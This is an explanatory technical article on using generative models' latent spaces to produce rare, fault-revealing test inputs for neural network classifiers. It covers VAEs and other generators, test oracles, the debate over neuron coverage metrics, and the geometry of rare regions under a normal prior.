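# Using latent-space generative models to produce rare, fault-revealing test inputs for neural networks

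## What does it mean to test a neural network with generated inputs?

Latent-space testing is a family of methods for finding inputs on which a trained neural network, called the network under test, makes mistakes. The tester uses a generative model, which is trained on example data and can produce new inputs resembling those examples. The model produces each input from a short numerical code, and the tester searches the space of these codes, called the latent space. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. The most probable class is the prediction. The search often targets rare inputs, which seldom occur in the data but may well turn up in use.

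### Why ordinary testing falls short

Someone testing ordinary software can work from a specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what should come out, and from the code, whose branches show which parts a test has exercised. A neural network has no such specification. Nobody writes down what makes an image a zero; training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The code doesn't help much either, because the same components of a network run for every input, as Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage*. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code of each of their fifteen networks, some of which sorted photographs into the many classes of the ImageNet collection. Ten photographs are not an adequate test of such a network. Pei and colleagues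 proposed counting active neurons instead, which the next section discusses.

The standard practice is to split a dataset at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, the held-out test set. This gives a fair estimate of how often the network errs on data similar to what was collected. It reveals little about unusual inputs, because they are as rare in the test set as in the full dataset. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that separates faces from cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. The test set can reveal this fault only if it contains such a face. They also give a real example, a Tesla whose Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. Collecting more data helps only slowly, because a situation that occurs once in 100,000 images takes roughly 100,000 labelled images to see once.

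An easier approach is to alter existing images. Pei and colleagues changed pixels step by step until networks trained for the same task disagreed, and found thousands of disagreements. To keep the images realistic, they allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, or adding small black patches to imitate dirt on the lens. But darkening a photograph of a left-hand bend cannot turn it into a photograph of a different road. Pei and colleagues also warn that the number of failures found this way is a bad measure of a test set, since tiny changes to one failing image yield any number of others with the same cause. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) object more generally that pixel edits do not vary an image's features, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes.

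Larger pixel edits soon produce images that no longer depict anything. This matters because a network does not crash on a meaningless input, as *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) notes. It will assign a class to television static of the right dimensions, and an "error" on static is of little interest.

The tester therefore wants a way to change an image's features while keeping the image plausible. An image has far fewer features than pixels. Dola and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with dSprites, an artificial dataset of black-and-white images of simple shapes. Each image has 4,096 pixels (64 by 64), but only five features vary: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. When they trained a generative model with six latent dimensions on these images, five dimensions appeared to match the five features and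 the sixth did nothing. Changing the value of one dimension moved the shape across the frame, and changing another rotated it.

### The variational autoencoder

The model in that example was a variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). Its encoder network turns an input into a code, and its decoder network turns a code back into an input. A plain autoencoder has the same two parts but is trained only to reproduce its input, so its codes can lie anywhere, and a point chosen between them may decode to nonsense. VAE training also constrains where the codes lie.

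For an input $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension $j$. The model then draws a latent vector $z$, setting each coordinate to $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder receives $z$ and produces a reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training data:

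$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for this input, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over inputs for a given code, and $p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution assumed for codes in general. Kingma and Welling used a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions.

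The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. When both are normal it has a simple form:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

In one dimension, a code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL penalty of zero, while a code with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of about 6.3. The KL term therefore pulls codes towards the origin and stops them from shrinking into isolated points. On its own, it would give every image the same code, leaving the decoder with no information about the image, but the reconstruction term prevents this. Balancing the two terms makes the codes overlap and fill the space around the origin, with similar images close together.

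After training, the tester can draw a latent vector from the prior and pass it to the decoder to get a new image. Kingma and Welling illustrated this with a two-dimensional latent space for handwritten digits. They decoded a grid of points spaced evenly in probability under the prior and printed the images side by side, showing how one digit gradually changes into another.

The standard normal prior is useful for testing because it has a formula, so a tester can calculate the probability of any region of the latent space without looking at images. The later definition of a rare input relies on such calculations. They are only as reliable as the VAE's training, which can leave imperfect reconstructions and codes that do not fully match the assumed prior.

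### Other generative models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that turns latent vectors into images, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2014). The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) likens them to an art forger and an art expert. In the ideal case, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. The generator serves as the decoder, but a GAN has no encoder and so no ready way to find the latent vector of a real photograph. Testers who use GANs therefore usually start from generated images.

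StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), is a GAN with an extra latent space. A small network turns the latent vector $z$ into another vector, $w$, which controls each layer of the generator. The extra space is meant to handle combinations of features that are missing from the training data. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, no region of the original space should produce one, so the space has to bend to close the gap, which tangles hair length with sex. The intermediate space does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so its directions can correspond more cleanly to single features, but there is also no simple formula for how probable a point in it is. Users of StyleGAN often apply truncation, which replaces $w$ with $\bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$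 is the average vector and $\psi$ is at most 1. A smaller $\psi$ gives more realistic images but less variety.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) describes the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which replaces each encoder output vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of fixed size. The decoder receives only these entries. One model in the paper represents a 128 by 128 pixel colour image as a 32 by 32 grid of entries from a codebook of 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. The prior over entries is uniform during training. Afterwards, a separate model is fitted to learn which entries tend to occur together, and it generates new grids to decode.

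Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training adds a little random noise to a real image at each of many steps until almost none of the image is left. In the notation of the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), step $t$ draws $x_t$ from a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is a small number fixed in advance. In the formulation that *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) made standard, a network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. The starting noise serves as a latent vector, but it is as large as the image, so the basic diffusion model lacks the compact latent space of a VAE.

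*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between the distributions of features that a fixed image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better, but a generator that makes bad images can get the same score as one that makes good images with too little variety.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

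A generated image has no label, so the tester needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the network's output for that image counts as a failure. Every oracle in use is an imperfect substitute for knowing the right answer.

The simplest oracle is a known label. Some generators take a class as input, so a tester can request an image of a 7 and count any other prediction as a failure. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses this approach. But the generator may not produce the requested class. If the image looks more like a 1, a network that outputs 1 is right, and the test wrongly records a failure. Merabishvili and colleagues therefore had people check the images, and in one setting on handwritten digits the reviewers accepted only 11 of 25.

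A differential oracle runs two networks trained for the same task and reports a failure when they disagree, so it needs no labels. For networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, disagreement has to be defined by a threshold. In their 2024 experiments, Dola and colleagues required the two outputs to have opposite signs and to differ by more than 5% of the output range. If two classifiers give different classes to an image that has one true class, at least one of them is wrong, but the oracle cannot identify which, and the network under test may be right. The oracle also misses every mistake that the two networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this was a small problem in practice because developers usually train their networks independently. That seems optimistic for networks trained on the same data, because gaps in the data are likely to cause some of the same mistakes in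 both.

A prediction-flip oracle needs only one network. The tester derives a new input from an existing one, the seed, and reports a failure if the prediction changes. This assumes that the true class has stayed the same. If the alteration turned a 3 into an 8, the flip is correct behaviour, and if the network was wrong about the seed, the flip may even be a correction. The oracle also misses errors when the network makes the same wrong prediction for both inputs. Duan and colleagues, who use this oracle, call flips signs of unstable decisions, not definite errors.

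People can settle questions that the automatic rules cannot, especially whether the image shows anything at all. But human judgement is slow and expensive, and people can be unsure too. They may disagree about a badly written digit, and Pei and colleagues observe that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it. Most studies rely mainly on an automatic oracle and ask people to check a sample of the inputs.

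### An example with handwritten zeros

Dola and colleagues illustrate the approach with handwritten zeros. In a simplified version of their example, a VAE trained only on zeros has two latent dimensions, the first for slant and the second for stroke thickness. The point (0, 0) decodes to an upright zero of medium thickness. The figures below for the network's output are invented.

The tester chooses the point (2.5, −2), which the decoder turns into a thin zero that leans sharply to the right. The network under test gives this image a probability of 0.55 of being a 6 and 0.40 of being a 0, so it predicts 6. Because the VAE was trained only on zeros, the known-label oracle reports a failure. The differential oracle also reports a failure if a second classifier outputs 0, but not if that classifier outputs 6 too. If the seed is the upright zero and the network classified it correctly, the prediction-flip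 oracle reports a failure as well. A person then looks at the image. If the stroke is so thin that the loop no longer closes, the image may no longer be a zero, in which case the failure is an artefact.

An ordinary test set would probably not contain a zero this thin and slanted. Under the standard normal prior, a slant of 2.5 or more comes up about once in 160 draws, and a thickness of −2 or less about once in 44, so both come up together about once in 7,000. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, of which roughly 1,000 are zeros. If those zeros followed the prior exactly, the chance of finding at least one this extreme would be about 13%. With the decoder, the tester can generate one by choosing the slant and thickness values directly.

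Real latent spaces usually have more dimensions, and those dimensions don't come with labels such as "slant". Several features may change together along one dimension, and there is no reliable way to list the features a latent space has captured.

### Sampling points and combining them

The zero at (2.5, −2) came from sampling, in which the tester picks a new point, either by drawing from the prior or by aiming at a chosen region, and decodes it. The other basic operation combines existing points. Given latent vectors $z_a$ and $z_b$, the tester forms $(1-\lambda)z_a + \lambda z_b$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The point halfway between thin zeros at (−2.5, −2) and (2.5, −2) is (0, −2), which gives a thin upright zero. If the inputs belong to different classes, a small $\lambda$ moves a seed slightly towards the other class, and the tester can look for the point at which the prediction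 changes. StyleGAN allows a variant in which some layers take their vector from one image and the rest from another. Karras and colleagues note that features absent from both endpoints may appear partway between them.

The choice of operation also limits the choice of oracle. A freshly sampled point has no seed, so the tester has no earlier prediction to compare with and must rely on a known label, a second network or a person. A combined point has a seed, but the further it moves towards another class, the less safe it is to assume that the seed's label still applies.

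## What do measures of neuron activation count, and what do they miss?

A decoder can generate unlimited test inputs, so testers need a way to judge how thorough a set of tests is. The share of code that the tests run does not show this for a neural network, so researchers looked for something to count inside the network under test, and most chose its neurons.

A neuron adds up the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the layers after it, rather like a line of code that did not run. Pei and colleagues called a neuron active when its output exceeds a threshold $t$. They defined the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ as the share of neurons that at least one input activates:

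$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons and $\phi(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. (The formula in the original paper has "for all $x$" instead of "there exists an $x$", which contradicts the paper's own definition in words.)

The argument for counting activated neurons is that different neurons detect different features. Pei and colleagues checked this on a network with 268 neurons, using pairs of handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. The set of active neurons therefore carries some information about what is in the image.

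### Finer measures

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the standard test sets through five networks. For ResNet20, an image classifier, coverage fell from 99% at a threshold of 0.5 to 14% at 0.75. With a threshold of zero, coverage ranged from 68% to 100% across the networks. If ordinary data already activate every neuron, generated tests cannot increase coverage.

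The DeepGauge framework added measures based on the outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. Let $low_n$ and $high_n$ be the smallest and largest of these for neuron $n$. K-multisection neuron coverage divides the range between them into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(n,x) \in S^n_i\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

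Two further measures count outputs beyond the range. Let $Up$ be the set of neurons that some test input pushes above $high_n$, and $Low$ the set that some input pushes below $low_n$. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the first:

$$NBC(T) = \frac{|Up| + |Low|}{2\,|N|} \qquad SNAC(T) = \frac{|Up|}{|N|}$$

Ordinary test sets rarely reach these regions. Usman and colleagues found values below 7% for both measures on all five networks.

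Surprise coverage looks at many neurons at once. It starts from a score $s(x)$, which measures how far the neuron outputs for an input lie from those for the training data. Versions of the measure differ in how they calculate this distance. The tester picks an upper limit $B$, divides the scores from 0 to $B$ into $m$ equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test:

$$SC(T) = \frac{|\{i \in \{1,\dots,m\} : \exists x \in T,\ s(x) \in (\tfrac{B(i-1)}{m}, \tfrac{Bi}{m}]\}|}{m}$$

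A test set gets a high score if its inputs lie at many different distances from the training data.

### A network with three neurons

Suppose that a network has three neurons, A, B and C, and that the output of each ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data. Three test inputs produce these outputs:

| Test input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |

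With a threshold of zero, input 1 activates A and C, so neuron coverage is 2/3. Inputs 2 and 3 activate the same two neurons, so coverage stays the same. Only an input that gives B a positive output would raise it.

For k-multisection coverage with $k = 4$, each neuron has four sections of width 1, which makes 12 in total. Input 1 reaches the first section of A, the first of B and the fourth of C, for a score of 3/12. Input 2 adds the third section of A and the second of C, which brings the score to 5/12, or 42%. Input 3 reaches the third section of A again and overshoots the range of C, so it adds nothing. It does raise boundary coverage from 0 to 1/6 and strong activation coverage from 0 to 1/3. (If these are ReLU neurons, no output can fall below zero, so boundary coverage can never exceed 50%.)

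These calculations use only the neuron activations, not the picture itself. Input 3 could be an unusually bold digit or television static, and its scores would be the same as long as the activations were.

### How DeepXplore uses coverage

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, combines neuron coverage with a differential oracle. The algorithm starts from an image that several networks all assign to the same class $c$. It picks one of the networks, $j$, at random and changes the image so as to increase

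$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2\, \phi(n,x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms keep the other networks confident in the class while lowering the confidence of network $j$. The third raises the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

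At each step, the algorithm calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each pixel, adjusts the result to satisfy the tester's constraints, and changes the image slightly in that direction. When the networks disagree, it saves the image, updates its record of active neurons, and moves on to the next seed. It stops when neuron coverage reaches a chosen level.

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term by switching it on and off in three experiments, each with 2,000 handwritten digits as seeds. With the term on, neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14%, and the average pixel distance between the generated images and their seeds grew by 7 to 30%. Pei and colleagues interpreted the greater distance as a gain in diversity that was worth losing some failures with a shared cause. But the algorithm could change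 only the overall brightness in these experiments, so a greater distance mostly means an image that is much lighter or darker than its seed. The increase in distance is therefore weak evidence that coverage leads to different kinds of failure.

### Combinations of neurons

The measures so far can reach 100% even if no test activates two particular neurons together. *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adapting combinatorial testing, in which programmers check combinations of a program's settings. A group of $t$ neurons in one layer has $2^t$ possible on/off patterns. The paper's dense measure is the share of all such patterns, over all groups of $t$ neurons in the layer, that the tests produce. Its sparse measure is the share of groups for which the tests produce every pattern.

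In one example, four tests of four neurons produce the activation patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The neurons form six pairs, each with four possible patterns, for 24 in all. Neurons 1 and 3 always match, as do neurons 2 and 4, so these two pairs show only 00 and 11. The tests therefore cover 20 of the 24 patterns (83% dense coverage) and complete four of the six pairs (67% sparse coverage).

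Ma and colleagues tried this on two small networks for handwritten digits. They first removed every seed image that random pixel changes had already turned into an error, then sampled 50 of the rest. A solver changed these images to target patterns the tests had not yet covered, and about 10% of the resulting images caused errors, compared with none of the random ones. But the choice of seeds guaranteed that the random images would cause none, and the comparison cannot separate the benefit of coverage from that of using a solver. The amount of computation is another difficulty, because a layer of 64 neurons has 8,064 patterns for pairs alone, and one of 4,096 neurons has more than 33 million.

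Latent-space testing uses the same combinatorial idea in t-way coverage, which counts combinations of values in the latent dimensions of a generative model. These dimensions are easy to confuse with the inner layers of the network under test, which researchers also call "latent". Ma and colleagues use the word this way, and Latent Space Class Dispersion, a measure proposed in 2025, is likewise computed in the tested network's own feature space. That space has no decoder for turning a chosen point into an image and no prior for estimating how common the point is. It also changes whenever developers retrain the network.

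### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

A coverage measure is worth using if raising it leads to faults that testers would otherwise miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes two early studies that cast doubt on whether neuron coverage does this. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests that raised coverage and found the networks did not improve accordingly. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified an attack algorithm so that it also raised neuron coverage, and it became worse at producing errors.

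Yang and colleagues repeated the first study with more networks and larger images. They rotated, blurred, brightened or otherwise altered training images, and kept the altered images that the network misclassified and that raised coverage. They added these to the training data in stages, retraining the network each time. Coverage rose with each stage, but none of their measures of the network's quality improved steadily.

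A second experiment compared retraining on misclassified images that raised coverage with retraining on misclassified images that did not. The difference was not statistically significant on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This does not prove that coverage made no difference, but a large benefit would probably have shown up. Both experiments measured how useful tests are for retraining, which only indirectly indicates how well they find faults.

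In a more direct comparison, attacks that only follow the network's gradient towards an error produced significantly more misclassified images than the coverage-driven tool did. But retraining on those attacks did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven tool had found, so the two methods expose different weaknesses. It is unclear whether coverage explains this difference, since the tool also alters images in its own way.

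In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language models. They tested models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which are old and small by current standards, because the measures require access to every neuron and take more computation as models grow. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets by changing characters or words. The changes left the prediction intact in one set and caused an error in the other. Adding the error-causing texts to the originals raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones. In models of Llama-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and 21.6 with the harmless ones. Coverage rose because the texts were new, almost regardless of whether the model misclassified them.

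The same study also provides the strongest evidence in favor of these measures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 texts by repeated random alteration, and 1,589 of them caused errors. They then ran the search again, keeping texts that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. With neuron coverage alone, the search found 1,604 errors, an increase small enough to be due to chance. With boundary coverage it found 1,815, and with a combination of three measures it found 2,045, which is 29% more than the random search. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal can accumulate over many rounds. However, the combination took almost three times as long to run as neuron coverage alone.

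Another defence is that critics expect the wrong thing of coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that in ordinary software a single failing test usually covers less of the program than a large set of passing ones. Coverage should show whether the tests have missed whole areas, and a set of only edge cases may miss most of them. They also object that most studies count only adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to fool the network) as faults, although developers also make mistakes such as errors in the training code. These are fair points, but coverage is ultimately meant to ensure that tests find faults, as Kim and colleagues agree, and there is little evidence so far that it does.

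### Variety and noise

Coverage might still be useful if it showed how varied a test set is. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tested this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked 100 of these images at random and made 10,000 copies of them with faint random noise added, then did the same with 100,000 copies. A measure of variety should score the real test set highest. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage that the training data had already achieved on one network, ResNet50. Surprise coverage is given as a number of buckets, and the last row is a newer measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed.

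| Measure | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| K-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 1.75% | 4.85% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0% | 0.97% | 2.62% |
| Surprise coverage (one version) | 422 | 675 | 987 |
| Neural Coverage | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

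The real images rank last on all five older measures. The pattern is similar on most of the other networks and settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, where more images meant more coverage, even if the images were copies.

Another of their experiments shows that boundary measures respond to noise whether or not it causes errors. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images and kept only changes that did not alter the network's prediction. With one type of noise, these images raised boundary coverage on ResNet50 by 3.33 points, while the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images did not raise it.

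Ren and colleagues got a more favourable result with text. They compared original texts with altered copies of a small sample, and coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of model, measure and setting. It also ranked sets by class balance in 30 of 33. The results may differ because they averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which dampens the effect of changing a few words. If so, activation measures can register variety when small changes to the input have little effect on the neurons, but noise in photographs has a larger effect.

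### Neural Coverage and its critics

The newer measure in the table, Neural Coverage (NLC), drops thresholds and sections altogether. Yuan and colleagues argue that neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one at a time loses information. They drew up eight requirements for a good measure, among them that it should use the exact output values, take account of correlations between neurons and need no tuning. NLC is based on the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which shows how strongly their outputs vary together across the test set:

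$$NLC(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. Noisy copies of one image produce similar outputs and add little variance, so NLC ranks the three sets correctly.

Kim and colleagues reply that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. Suppose that two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although no test has been removed. In practice, plain NLC fell for every model Ren and colleagues tested when they added error-causing texts to their original set.

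Yuan and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of ±10 come first, the algorithm ignores ±5 and the score stays at 100. If ±5 comes first, it keeps all four outputs and the score ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% on ImageNet. These differences are modest, but a developer would expect the same tests to give the same score.

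NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage of a neural network need not work like coverage of a program, and that testers should push the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept this reasoning for automatic search, and they do not object to the experiments in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide one. They do criticize how NLC combines layers. In their measurements, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the score reflects almost nothing about the others. NLC was supposed to reflect all layers, though one could defend the imbalance on the ground that deeper layers capture more meaningful features.

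Kim and colleagues also dispute the test with noisy copies. They argue that variety depends on the point of view, and that a network may respond differently to images that look alike to a person. To show this, they compared the distribution of neuron outputs for the full test set with that for noisy copies of 100 images. Copies of randomly chosen images gave almost the same distribution as the full set, while copies of 100 similar images gave a very different one. This is a good reason not to treat variety as a single quantity. But it does not make the older measures suitable for a tester who wants to know whether the tests include thin digits or wet roads, because noisy copies of 100 photographs contain these only if the originals do.

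### Unrealistic inputs

The remaining objection is that inputs that would never occur in use can raise coverage. Boundary coverage rises when a neuron's output leaves the range seen in training, and the easiest way to cause that may be to use an image unlike any in the training data. A search that maximises coverage can therefore drift towards meaningless images. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa raised the same objection in 2021 in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*.

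Testers can add a separate filter to keep altered images close to their seeds. In their guided search, Yuan and colleagues accepted an altered image only if the alteration affected fewer than 20% of its pixels or changed no pixel by more than 40% of the full brightness range. This filter also rules out many realistic changes. A digit written with a different slant differs from the original in many pixels, often from black to white, so it would fail both conditions.

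Separating realistic images from unrealistic ones requires a model of the inputs, and so does measuring which features the tests have varied. A generative model can serve both purposes, and in 2023 Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used the latent space of a VAE to measure coverage. But such a measure gives a test set the same score whichever network is being tested, so it does not show how much of a particular network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised.

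## When is an input rare in a latent space?

A VAE's prior assigns a probability to every region of the latent space, so a tester can generate inputs from regions that random sampling would seldom reach. Dola and colleagues look for latent vectors at an unusual distance from the origin, rather than those with the lowest probability density. The two criteria differ because, in many dimensions, samples from a standard normal distribution almost never fall near the origin, where the density is highest.

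### Why samples lie in a shell

Under a standard normal prior, the density at a latent vector depends only on its distance $r$ from the origin. It is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the origin and falls as $r$ grows. But the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and there is very little volume near the origin. In nine dimensions, a ball of radius 0.75 has about 1/262,000 of the volume of a ball of radius 3.

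A sample's squared distance from the origin is $r^2 = z_1^2 + \dots + z_k^2$. Each squared coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of $k$ and a variance of $2k$. In 100 dimensions, $r^2$ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, so most samples lie between 9.3 and 10.7 from the origin. In general, samples gather in a shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{k}$, and the shell's thickness hardly changes as $k$ grows.

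*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a normal distribution over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples almost never look like it. Each pixel is likely to be fairly close to grey, but it is extremely unlikely that all of them will be very close at once.

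### From a target density to two radii

The distance $r$ follows the chi distribution, whose density is

$$f_k(r) = \frac{r^{k-1}e^{-r^2/2}}{2^{k/2-1}\,\Gamma(k/2)}$$

The factor $r^{k-1}$ reflects the growing volume and $e^{-r^2/2}$ the falling density. The denominator, which contains the gamma function $\Gamma$, makes the total probability 1. Let $F_k(r)$ be the probability that a sample lies within distance $r$ of the origin. To find a shell that holds a share $d$ of the probability, the tester leaves half of the remainder on each side:

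$$r_{in} = F_k^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1-d}{2}\right) \qquad r_{out} = F_k^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1+d}{2}\right)$$

In two dimensions, $F_2(r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, so the outer radius is $\sqrt{-2\ln\frac{1-d}{2}}$. For $d = 0.97$ this gives $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.015} = 2.898$, and for $d = 0.99$ it gives $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.005} = 3.255$. Dola and colleagues use these outer radii in a worked example. The corresponding inner radii are 0.174 and 0.100. The thin, slanted zero from the first section, at (2.5, −2), has a radius of 3.20, which puts it between the two outer circles.

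Dola and colleagues describe the shell as the thinnest one with the required probability, but their figures are for a shell that leaves equal probability in the two tails. The thinnest shell with probability 0.97 would end at about 2.68. This makes little practical difference as long as testers use one rule throughout.

The inner radius is tiny in two dimensions but soon becomes substantial. For $d = 0.9999$ the shells are:

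| Latent dimensions | Inner radius | Outer radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.22 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 5.95 |
| 30 | 2.95 | 8.36 |

### Two rare zones

To get rare inputs, the tester chooses a target density, which despite its name is a range of cumulative probabilities, such as 0.9999 to 0.999999. The tests must lie between the shells for the two ends of that range.

The VAE that Dola and colleagues used for handwritten digits has nine latent dimensions. The shell for 0.9999 runs from 0.749 to 5.952, and the shell for 0.999999 from 0.442 to 6.814. Removing the smaller shell from the larger leaves two separate zones:

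| Zone | Distance from the origin | Probability | Density compared with the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 0.442 to 0.749 | 0.0000495 | 76% to 91% |
| Outer | 5.952 to 6.814 | 0.0000495 | less than one 40-millionth |

The density at the median distance, about 2.9, is only 1.5% of the density at the origin. Points in the inner zone therefore have about 50 times the density of an ordinary sample, although samples fall there as rarely as in the outer zone. A sample is rare here if its distance from the origin is unusual, whether its density is low or high.

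In the outer zone, several features usually differ from the average at once. For example, the radius is 6 if all nine coordinates are 2 or −2. A single coordinate is at least this far from zero about once in 22 draws, but all nine are very rarely this far out together. In the inner zone, every feature is close to average, and it is less clear why a network should fail on such inputs. Perhaps the regions for different digits meet near the origin, so the decoder produces ambiguous shapes there. Dola and colleagues draw tests from both zones but count the failures together, so we cannot tell from their results whether this is the reason.

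A tester who relies on the radius can also miss an input with one extreme feature. Suppose one coordinate is 4 and the other eight are 1. A given coordinate is at least 4 away from zero in only about one in 16,000 draws, but the radius is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9, well inside the ordinary shell. If the extreme coordinate controls slant, the tester would class a wildly slanted digit as normal.

### The cost of drawing at random

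The simplest way to reach the rare zones is to draw latent vectors from the prior and discard those whose radius falls outside the zones. Together the two zones hold 0.000099 of the probability, so a hit takes about 10,100 draws on average. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 30,000 draws, and a set of 16,000 rare tests takes about 160 million. Raising the target density to between 0.999999 and 0.99999999 multiplies these draw counts by 100.

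Dola and colleagues tried this with a VAE for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Of 543 million draws, 53,900 landed in the zones, almost exactly the predicted rate. Their own method avoids the wasted draws by constructing points that satisfy the limits.

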